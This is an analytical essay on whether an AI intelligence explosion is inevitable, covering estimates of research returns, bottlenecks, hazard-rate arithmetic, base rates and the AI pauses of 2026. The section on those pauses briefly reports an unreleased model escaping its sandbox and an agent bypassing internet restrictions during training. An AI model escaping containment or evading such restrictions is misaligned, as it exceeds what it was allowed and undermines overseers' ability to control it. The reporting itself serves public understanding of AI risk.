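Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, so the computers are 16 times as fast after 3.75 years, and every later doubling takes three months. At four years, when speed becomes infinite in the original example, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. They are 512 times as fast after five years and about 540 million times as fast after ten. Speed no longer becomes infinite at a finite date, but it still grows far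 more than it would have at the initial pace of one doubling every two years, which would have produced only a 32-fold increase in a decade.

Growth can also be faster than exponential with the floor in place. If each generation after the fourth multiplies speed by 3, then 4, then 5 and so on, instead of always by 2, the computers are 5,760 times as fast after 4.75 years and about 29 million times as fast after 5.75. Speed eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but it has no asymptote because only four generations fit into a year. In the growth equation, faster-than-exponential growth always has an asymptote, because every exponent above 1 produces one. Ord argues that growth without an asymptote is the normal outcome once a model includes the length of each round.

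Ord sketches an explosion in stages. Growth starts as an exponential at human speed and accelerates as machines shorten the generation time. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, then flattens as capability nears some limit. Even without a vertical asymptote, the middle stages would be disruptive to live through. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year.

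### Estimates of the returns

When progress is steady, one can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1. In their model, AI systems that fully automated AI research could then produce far better systems within months on the same hardware.

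Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI (2025) estimated r separately for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, as reported in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last is entirely above 1. In the other two subfields, the chance that r is too low for runaway growth is more than 5%, so runaway growth isn't nearly certain there even if the model behind the estimates is exactly right.

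Chan and colleagues also calculated that, at the central estimates averaged over the three subfields (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a rough estimate of the recent pace for training efficiency, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

The same series reaches infinity at about 19 months, only two months later, so the model cannot be right about the end of the process. It may fail much sooner, because the third doubling takes 2.6 months and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now last three months or more. To keep pace, AI systems would have to find large improvements that need no new training run, or make the runs much shorter.

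The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Duplicated effort should keep λ at 1 or below. If r stays at about 1.39 but λ is 1, then β is 0.72 and the growth exponent falls from 1.39 to 1.28. Progress then takes about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast.

The estimates of r could be too high or too low. AI companies were rapidly adding computing power during the years that the data cover, and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on it. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in a field, a rough proxy that could bias the result either way.

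Cunningham and colleagues get an r of about 1, on the threshold, because they assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. But published estimates of the growth in software efficiency vary a lot. The table shows the r that each estimate would imply if research effort still tripled each year.

| What the estimate covers | Gain in software efficiency per year | Implied r |
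|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.00 |
| Whole development process, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 |
| Whole development process, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.10 |

Published estimates of r range from well below the threshold to more than twice it. The estimates also overlap in authorship, since Davidson co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues and Whitfill co-wrote the one by Cunningham and colleagues. All of them extrapolate from periods when people did the research to how productive machines will be. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) fairly calls the evidence for runaway growth in software "not conclusive" and recommends preparing for it anyway.

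### Objections to sustained growth

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth in machine intelligence to slow down. One is that research productivity falls over time. The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb on how many researchers it takes to keep a field advancing at the same rate. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

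Research productivity in chips has fallen sharply, but that alone doesn't put r below 1. Every estimate of r already includes this decline, which β represents. Over those four decades, the number of researchers doubled about four times while the number of transistors per chip doubled about 20 times, which makes r about 5. Chan and colleagues caution that Bloom's team measured research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower. Bloom's data also imply far smaller returns for crop yields than for chips. Thorstad's evidence therefore rules out the assumption that ideas stay equally easy to find, but it leaves open whether an automated workforce would grow fast enough to compensate.

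His objection about bottlenecks is stronger, because the basic equation leaves them out. If AI makes 90% of research work instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, research becomes ten times as fast and can't get any faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe how bottlenecks could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress is rapid while AI improves that step until it needs almost no computing power, but overall efficiency no more than doubles.

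The most serious potential bottleneck is computing power for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not solve this problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size but also allows training runs to grow in the same proportion. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can substitute for experiments, but their findings were inconclusive.

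Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both might continue to speed up. That would relax the constraint but not remove it because, by Ord's theorem, an asymptote still requires the time per round to approach zero. Tasks that are hard to automate may be less of an obstacle. In the 2026 paper *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek extended the growth model to cover several technologies that improve one another. They found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

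Their model also allows for loops through the wider economy, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the loops add together, so a software loop at 0.7 of the required strength and economic loops totalling 0.4 would produce acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Loops that require new factories or new revenue would be much slower, however, so this result supports an eventual explosion more than a sudden one.

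Thorstad's next objection is that physical limits constrain computing, as chip components approach the size of atoms and use a great deal of energy. Nobody in this debate disputes that limits exist, and Chan and colleagues write that r must eventually fall below 1. But a process can grow a great deal before then. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, so only a fairly low ceiling would prevent it. The ceiling may be that low, because other limits could apply well before the fundamental limits of physics. Ord suggests several, such as the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the available training data. An explosion that began with one kind of machine might stall at the best version of that kind.

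The last of these objections is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess. Ord partly answers this, though not in reply to Thorstad. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, and an extra 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. Neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring intelligence.

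The loop depends on how much research a more capable machine gets done, and the choice of scale doesn't determine that. Most of the models above avoid measuring intelligence by treating A as software efficiency. As Ord notes, they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and each AI worker could be no more intelligent than before. He regards this as a lower bound, because AI companies could also use that labour to build more intelligent systems. Cunningham and colleagues warn, however, that the loop might accelerate only "narrow" abilities useful for optimising algorithms. Progress could then run away in tasks whose answers machines can check, while broader abilities improve much more slowly. That alone would not produce superintelligence as Chalmers defines it.

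### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the self-improvement loop as it is now, with people still doing part of the work. They calculate its strength by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the effect of greater AI capability on research effort, and the effect of greater software efficiency on AI capability. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips only if the product is above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate the returns to research at 1 and the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5. For progress to accelerate in this way, each additional point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

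To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's researchers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If the 16 points account for all of that increase, each point raises productivity by about 9%, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high but expects the effect per point to grow.

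The technology writer Ramez Naam sees a much larger gap. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) writes that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger "to sustain itself, let alone run away". His chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, another way to estimate how capability affects research. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which represents how much a more capable AI is worth compared with extra copies.

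Nobody has published that share. If it is 10%, the strength of the loop is between 0.10 and 0.20, which matches Naam's figure and is 5 to 10 times too weak for runaway growth. At 50%, the strength is between 0.49 and 0.98. At 100%, it is between 0.98 and 1.95, and the same model predicts runaway growth for most of that range. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, though it may have started near zero.

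Naam's figure is compatible with estimates of r above 1, because it describes a loop in which machines still do a small part of the research, while those estimates are for a loop in which machines do all of it. His conclusion that no sudden explosion is coming soon also depends on the machines' share staying low, or on other obstacles limiting the loop as that share rises. Experiments might be one such obstacle. On these numbers, if they continue to take half of all research spending, the loop stays below the threshold even if machines do all the thinking.

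Naam also argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, that each increase in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, and that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, summarises these arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view from data on research spending, which show that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before.

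Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in AI progress. Smith contrasts this with a November 2026 assessment by the evaluator METR, which found acceleration inside Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. Smith, who calls himself agnostic, had introduced Naam's essay by noting that its argument depends on many assumptions.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous mathematical problems within a few years, and he thinks AI research is similar enough for the same to happen there. In both fields, machines can check their answers and practise thousands of times. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

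If he is right, the machines' share of research would soon be much larger than it is in Naam's calculation. But the comparison with mathematics is less helpful for estimating the returns to that research, because a computer can check a proof with little computing power, whereas the only way to be sure that a training method works for the largest models may be to train one. Naam accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he calls for better data.

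Better data would narrow the disagreement but might not end it. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range cannot prove whether growth will run away unless we already know the form of the equation. A loop measured at 1.2 could weaken when the easy improvements run out, and one measured at 0.8 could strengthen as machines take over more of the work.

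## The argument that anything possible happens given enough time

Someone who thinks the self-improvement loop is too weak today can still call an intelligence explosion inevitable. They can argue that an explosion is possible, that each year brings some chance of one, and that there are many years to come. On this view, civilisation will eventually have an explosion, just as anyone who keeps throwing a pair of dice will eventually get a double six. If the argument is right, it shows that an explosion is eventually inevitable without any estimate of the returns to research.

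The reasoning works for dice because every throw has the same 1-in-36 chance and the player can keep throwing indefinitely. Technology may not meet these conditions.

### From a yearly chance to a total

At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of an explosion is 63% within a century and over 99% within five centuries. At 0.1% a year, the chance is under 10% within a century and takes about 3,000 years to reach 95%. Both rates make an explosion almost certain eventually, but at the lower rate it would probably not happen within our great-grandchildren's lifetimes.

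The yearly chance may rise as knowledge and computing power accumulate. If it starts at 0.1% and grows by 5% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 95% in just over a century, instead of the 3,000 years it would take at a constant 0.1%. Anyone who expects technology to keep advancing has some reason to assume such a rise.

The yearly chance could also fall if researchers run out of promising methods, investors lose patience or governments get better at prevention. Suppose it starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% a year, halving about every 34 years. The chance of an explosion within a century is then 35%, and the total never passes about 39%, however long civilisation lasts, so an explosion would probably never happen even though it remains possible every year.

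If no single year makes the event certain, it is sure to happen eventually only if the sum of the hazard rates over all future years grows without limit. If the sum approaches a finite number S and the yearly rates are small, the chance that the event never happens is roughly e^(−S). In the example, the rates add up to 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, so the event has about a 61% chance of never happening and a 39% chance of happening. For a 95% chance of happening, the rates must add up to about 3.

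Even if the yearly hazard rates add up without limit, this may mean little in practice. If the rate is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, an explosion is certain eventually, but it takes about 10^30 years to become as likely as not. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. If the rate falls faster, to a quarter of 1% in the second year and a ninth of 1% in the third, the total never reaches 2%.

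### Events that could come first

Humanity might die out or permanently ban the necessary research before an intelligence explosion happens. Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance of an explosion and a 0.5% chance of extinction or a permanent ban. One of these events will almost certainly happen eventually, but the explosion comes first in only about two cases out of three, so its probability never exceeds 67%. That probability could reach 95% only if the yearly chance of extinction or a permanent ban were about 0.05% or less.

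The argument from time also implies that humanity will inevitably die out before any intelligence explosion, because that too is possible and has some chance of happening each year. The two conclusions can't both be true, so a believer has to compare the two hazard rates, and that requires evidence about each.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested in his commentary on Chalmers's paper that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might destroy us before a singularity. Chalmers replied "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was happy with the conclusion that there will be a singularity unless defeaters prevent it, which include such catastrophes. That reply is enough for his conditional claim, but anyone who claims that an explosion will actually happen has to show that these dangers are small or temporary.

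These obstacles may be temporary. If the 0.5% risk shrinks by 2% a year, perhaps because people learn to prevent pandemics and wars, the chance that an intelligence explosion ever happens rises from 67% to about 85%. A ban rules out an explosion only if it is permanent. If a ban has a 1% chance of lapsing each year, it will almost certainly lapse eventually, making an explosion possible again.

### Doubt about whether it is possible

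Someone might give 20% credence to the view that an intelligence explosion is impossible, for example because the gains from self-improvement always fade too soon. For that person, the probability of an explosion can't exceed 80%. Allowing more time doesn't raise that limit, because if an explosion is impossible, its chance of happening is zero in every year.

Waiting should make this person more doubtful. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year if an explosion is possible. The chance of a century passing without one is then 37% if an explosion is possible and 100% if it is not. After such a century, the person's credence that an explosion is impossible rises from 20% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.37), or about 41%, and the estimated chance of an explosion in the next year falls from 0.8% to 0.6%. So a reasonable estimate of the yearly chance can fall even if the true chance is constant.

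The table shows how much each assumption matters. The last row combines the shrinking chance of an explosion, a constant 0.5% risk of extinction or a permanent ban, and the 20% credence that an explosion is impossible.

| Assumptions | Within 100 years | Within 500 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1% a year | 10% | 39% | 100% |
| 1% a year, shrinking by 2% a year | 35% | 39% | 39% |
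| 1% a year, with a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction or a permanent ban | 52% | 67% | 67% |
| 1% a year, with 20% credence that it is impossible | 51% | 79% | 80% |
| The last three combined | 24% | 26% | 26% |

These inputs are illustrations, and nobody knows the true values. But none is extreme, and the total in each of the last four rows is well below the 95% needed for near-certainty.

### The technological completion conjecture

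The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a principle that would support the believer. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided scientific and technological development does not stop. The entry lists Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) among the works that propose it.

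The conjecture applies only if development continues, which extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation would prevent, so it does not predict that any particular technology will arrive. If the conjecture is 90% likely to be true and development has an 80% chance of continuing for long enough, a physically possible technology has a 72% chance of arriving by this reasoning. The conjecture allows for temporary halts, so civilisation could go through a thousand-year dark age and still develop every such technology eventually.

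A permanent ban on AI alone is a harder case. Physicists and doctors could continue their work, so development as a whole would not have ceased, and the conjecture implies that the ban would eventually fail. That may be right, but it is the point in dispute. The conjecture could also be false because some technologies are too hard to find. Physics allows far more kinds of machine than anyone could build and test, and there may be useful ones that no practical search would find.

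Even if the conjecture is true, it does not imply an intelligence explosion, because it concerns capabilities and an explosion is an event. People might reach superintelligence after a thousand years of slow research, without any explosion. A slow arrival would even rule an explosion out, because a world that already has superintelligence can no longer rise to it rapidly.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection, that Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to be significant because continued cultural development and the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade, would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the time limit. Three centuries of the Flynn effect would add 90 points at best, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. This answer relies on the deadline of centuries in Chalmers's argument. Someone who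 says only that superintelligence will arrive "eventually" would have to accept that Hanson's slow version also satisfies the claim.

### Many routes

Another reason for confidence is that several routes might lead to an intelligence explosion, and they are unlikely to all fail. If there are five independent routes, each with a 40% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. If the routes are fully correlated, so that they all succeed or all fail, that chance is 40%, the same as for a single route.

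Real routes are probably somewhere in between. Suppose building self-improving AI is equally likely to be easy, giving each route a 70% chance of success, or hard, giving each a 10% chance. Each route still has a 40% chance overall. At least one is almost certain to succeed if the problem is easy, but the chance is only 41% if it is hard. The average is about 70%, far below the 92% for independent routes.

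Chalmers rightly remarks that one sound argument for human-level AI is enough, even if the others fail. But someone who is unsure which arguments are sound needs to know whether a single mistake could undermine several of them. Arkady Plotnitsky, another commentator, suggested one such weakness, which is that the brain may be too complex for people to simulate it or to reproduce the evolution that led to it. Chalmers replied that he had allowed centuries for human-level AI partly for this reason, and that artificial evolution could take a different path from natural evolution.

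The routes share even more requirements after human-level AI. Whether the first such system comes from machine learning or brain emulation, an intelligence explosion still requires gains that don't fade too quickly, enough computing power for experiments, and people who allow the process to continue.

### Whether people can decline

When several groups could start an intelligence explosion, restraint prevents one only if all of them hold back. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 99% chance of holding back in any given year. The chance that all ten do so is about 90% for one year and 37% for a decade.

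Competition makes holding back harder, as Vinge argued. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and influence, while one that continues after its rivals stop may win the whole market. Continuing is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, even if every company would prefer that all of them stopped. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

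But this argument applies to developers who decide separately. An agreement with reliable inspections would link their decisions, since each could hold back on the condition that the others did. The employees who signed the July statement took this view, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

The race argument also depends on winning being worthwhile. A developer that expects to lose control of a superintelligence has little reason to build one first, particularly if its rivals have stopped. If enough developers came to expect this, the pressure to race would be much weaker. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely.

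People have sometimes turned down profitable technologies. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The possible examples are quite varied:

- Countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer.
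- Opposition among scientists has held back research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.
- Researchers have mostly avoided the genetic engineering of human embryos for reproduction.
- Few researchers deliberately infected volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines, although such trials could have produced results faster.

These cases show that people don't always build whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence that people could refrain from building superintelligence for centuries, because manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, and none of these technologies offered a country a decisive advantage over its rivals.

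Most of these restrictions could also survive a few violations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court imprisoned him, and the practice did not spread. A single violation of a ban on self-improving AI might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion, so the ban would have to work better than the rules He Jiankui broke.

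### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently shown that they can slow down voluntarily, at least for short periods. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after an AI agent in a training run bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and frontier training now runs without live internet access.

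Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He calls this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So competition did not prevent Anthropic from slowing down alone, though it probably limits how long such a delay can last.

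Anthropic's delay of a pretraining run may have only a tiny effect on AI progress. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI timelines, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff and existing models could keep looking for improvements.

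Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months.

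In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence itself, and found 37 days for the shorter wait and 126 for a 60-day wait. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risks. On these estimates, his proposed waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months.

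The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down a little. Lifland also wants a longer slowdown. He argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating with China, then resuming as slowly as the competition allows if the talks fail.

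Delays of this length hardly affect whether an explosion ever happens. In the earlier example with a 1% yearly chance of an explosion and a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction or a permanent ban, suppose that a pause removes the chance of an explosion for ten years but leaves the other risk unchanged. The probability that an explosion ever happens falls from 67% to 63%. A six-week pause lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A pause could matter much more if governments used it to agree on lasting limits, but that effect would come from the agreement rather than the delay.

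Neither the companies nor the US government is aiming for a permanent stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, yet calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A strict enough limit could prevent an explosion while allowing much of the progress leading up to one. In September, President Trump and AI company leaders agreed to a White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", although Amodei notes that it also encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators.

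US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it, and a US law alone would not bind developers in China.

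Even a worldwide ban would have to survive changes of government, wars and falling computing costs. If its chance of collapsing were only 0.5% a year, it would still be more likely than not to collapse within 139 years. Preventing an intelligence explosion for ever would require something more durable, but a ban that lasted even 14 years would give people far more time to make AI safe than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

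## Base rates, reference classes and extrapolated trends

A yearly chance of 1% grows into near-certainty within a few centuries, but the 1% needs justification. There are no known intelligence explosions from which to estimate a rate, so proponents often point to the record of technology in general. Experts once dismissed heavier-than-air flight and travel to the Moon, but engineers achieved both. Proponents argue that people who doubt machines will improve themselves to superintelligence are making the same mistake.

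Critics reply that this argument applies the success rate of technology as a whole to one unprecedented event, without evidence that the event is feasible or of when it would happen. Birds showed that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and human brains do the same for human-level AI. But nobody has seen any mind redesign itself into one a hundred times as capable.

The success rate is also hard to measure because people remember successes better than failures. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) lists 11 major advances in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. Davidson acknowledges that such a list is biased towards success. If the same fields had failed at 29 comparable goals, the base rate would be 11 in 40, or 28%. The 75-year median would also be too short as a forecast, because it leaves out unfinished projects.

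Defenders can answer that everyone needs a prior, meaning an estimate made before looking at the specific evidence, and that this includes people who call an explosion unlikely. A base rate from comparable cases is less arbitrary than a hunch. This is a good reason to start from a base rate, but it doesn't justify near-certainty, and the estimate still depends on which cases count as comparable.

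### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the daily chance is constant but unknown, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before any sunrises are observed. Under these assumptions, the probability of another sunrise after N in a row is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

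The same rule works for an event that has never happened. After n years without it, the chance that it happens next year is 1/(n + 2), as if we had seen one success and one failure before we started counting. The chance that it stays away for the next m years is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1)

Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the event happens within m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

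Most histories date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Seventy years have passed without an intelligence explosion, so the rule puts the chance of one in the next 50 years at 50/121, or about 41%. Davidson made a similar calculation for AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Using the 64 years without AGI up to 2020, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20%.

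Davidson presents this figure mainly to show what is wrong with it. The rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, falling to 83% when counting in two-year periods and rising to 99% when counting in months.

The rule also gives the same probability to all events with the same record. Human-level AI and an intelligence explosion both have no successes in 70 years, so both get 41%, although the explosion requires a machine that can do AI research and then several further steps. A time machine would also get 41% if physicists had been trying to build one since 1956.

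### When to start counting

Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years without an intelligence explosion. If each of those years counts as a failure, Laplace's rule puts the chance of an explosion in the next 50 years at 50/300,051, or under 0.02%. This is about 2,500 times lower than 41%, though both come from the same rule and the fact that no explosion has happened. Philosophers call this dependence on the choice of cases the reference class problem.

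Both starting dates are open to dispute, but 1956 is much more sensible because we can learn almost nothing about what computer scientists can do from a year in the Stone Age. Davidson handles early dates by giving less weight to years with fewer people, less economic growth or less technological progress. Depending on the measure, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as 139 to 220 trials instead of nearly 7,000. With those weights, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 15% to 19% for the next 50 years, compared with 0.7% if every year counts equally.

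Argument can settle some disputes about reference classes, but it depends on knowing how technology develops. Simply counting failures was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's method keeps Laplace's mathematics but replaces the 50% chance of success in the first year with a much lower one. If the first-year chance is 1 in N, his preferred version gives a 50% chance of success within N − 1 years. After n years of failure, the yearly chance falls to 1/(N + n).

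Seventy years of failure therefore lower a first-year chance of 1/300 only to 1/370, but lower Laplace's 1/2 to 1/72. Someone who always expected AI to take centuries has learned little from 70 years without it. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arrival soon.

The table applies both priors to the next 50 years, counting every year equally. Davidson considers starting the count in 2000, because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then, and in 1650, because philosophers were beginning to treat reasoning as manipulating symbols.

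| Start of the count | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 65% | 13% |
| 1956 | 41% | 12% |
| 1650 | 12% | 7% |
| 5000 BC | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 300,000 years ago | 0.02% | 0.02% |

With the lower first-year chance, it hardly matters whether the count starts in 1956 or 2000. The result now depends mostly on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes:

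- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build suggest about 1/300 on a conservative reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one.
- High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 suggest less than 1/100, since a higher figure would imply implausibly frequent breakthroughs.
- Inventions that transformed work and society suggest less than 1/130, if history contains two of them.
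- Notable mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170, the yearly chance that someone resolves an open one.

Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data, but he thinks they resemble AGI least, and the data come from a time when people wrote the proofs. He settles on roughly 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

He also counts trials in researchers' working years or increases in computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so each coming year contains more trials, and his central estimates rise to 8% and 15% respectively. After combining the three approaches and giving 10% credence to AGI being impossible, he gets 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

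A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, calls the method useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that research doesn't have to consist of separate attempts because the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might need. But the first-year chance still depends on judgement, and he says he sets several inputs by intuition.

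Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how good AI systems were or how fast they were improving. His 8% is therefore a starting point from 2021 that should be adjusted today for what AI has done since. Even his highest figure for 2100 is far below 95%, and it is the probability of AGI, not of an intelligence explosion.

### Extending the curve of progress

Trend arguments extend a curve instead of counting successes. Kurzweil's best-known curve shows that the computing power available for a given price has grown exponentially for more than a century, from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes to transistors. This is impressive evidence about hardware, but his conclusion also requires a link between hardware and intelligence. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on leading chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and asks in what sense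 computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The physicist Theodore Modis objects that rapid growth is usually the lower half of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they are at 32 and 31. After ten years they are at 1,024 and 506, and after 15 years the first has passed 32,000 while the second has almost stopped growing, at 970.

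Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one flattens. This has happened several times in computing, but it isn't guaranteed to continue. Modis's objection also has a limit, because you can't tell from the early part of an S-curve how high the ceiling is. With a ceiling of a million, the second quantity would still be at 1,023 after ten years.

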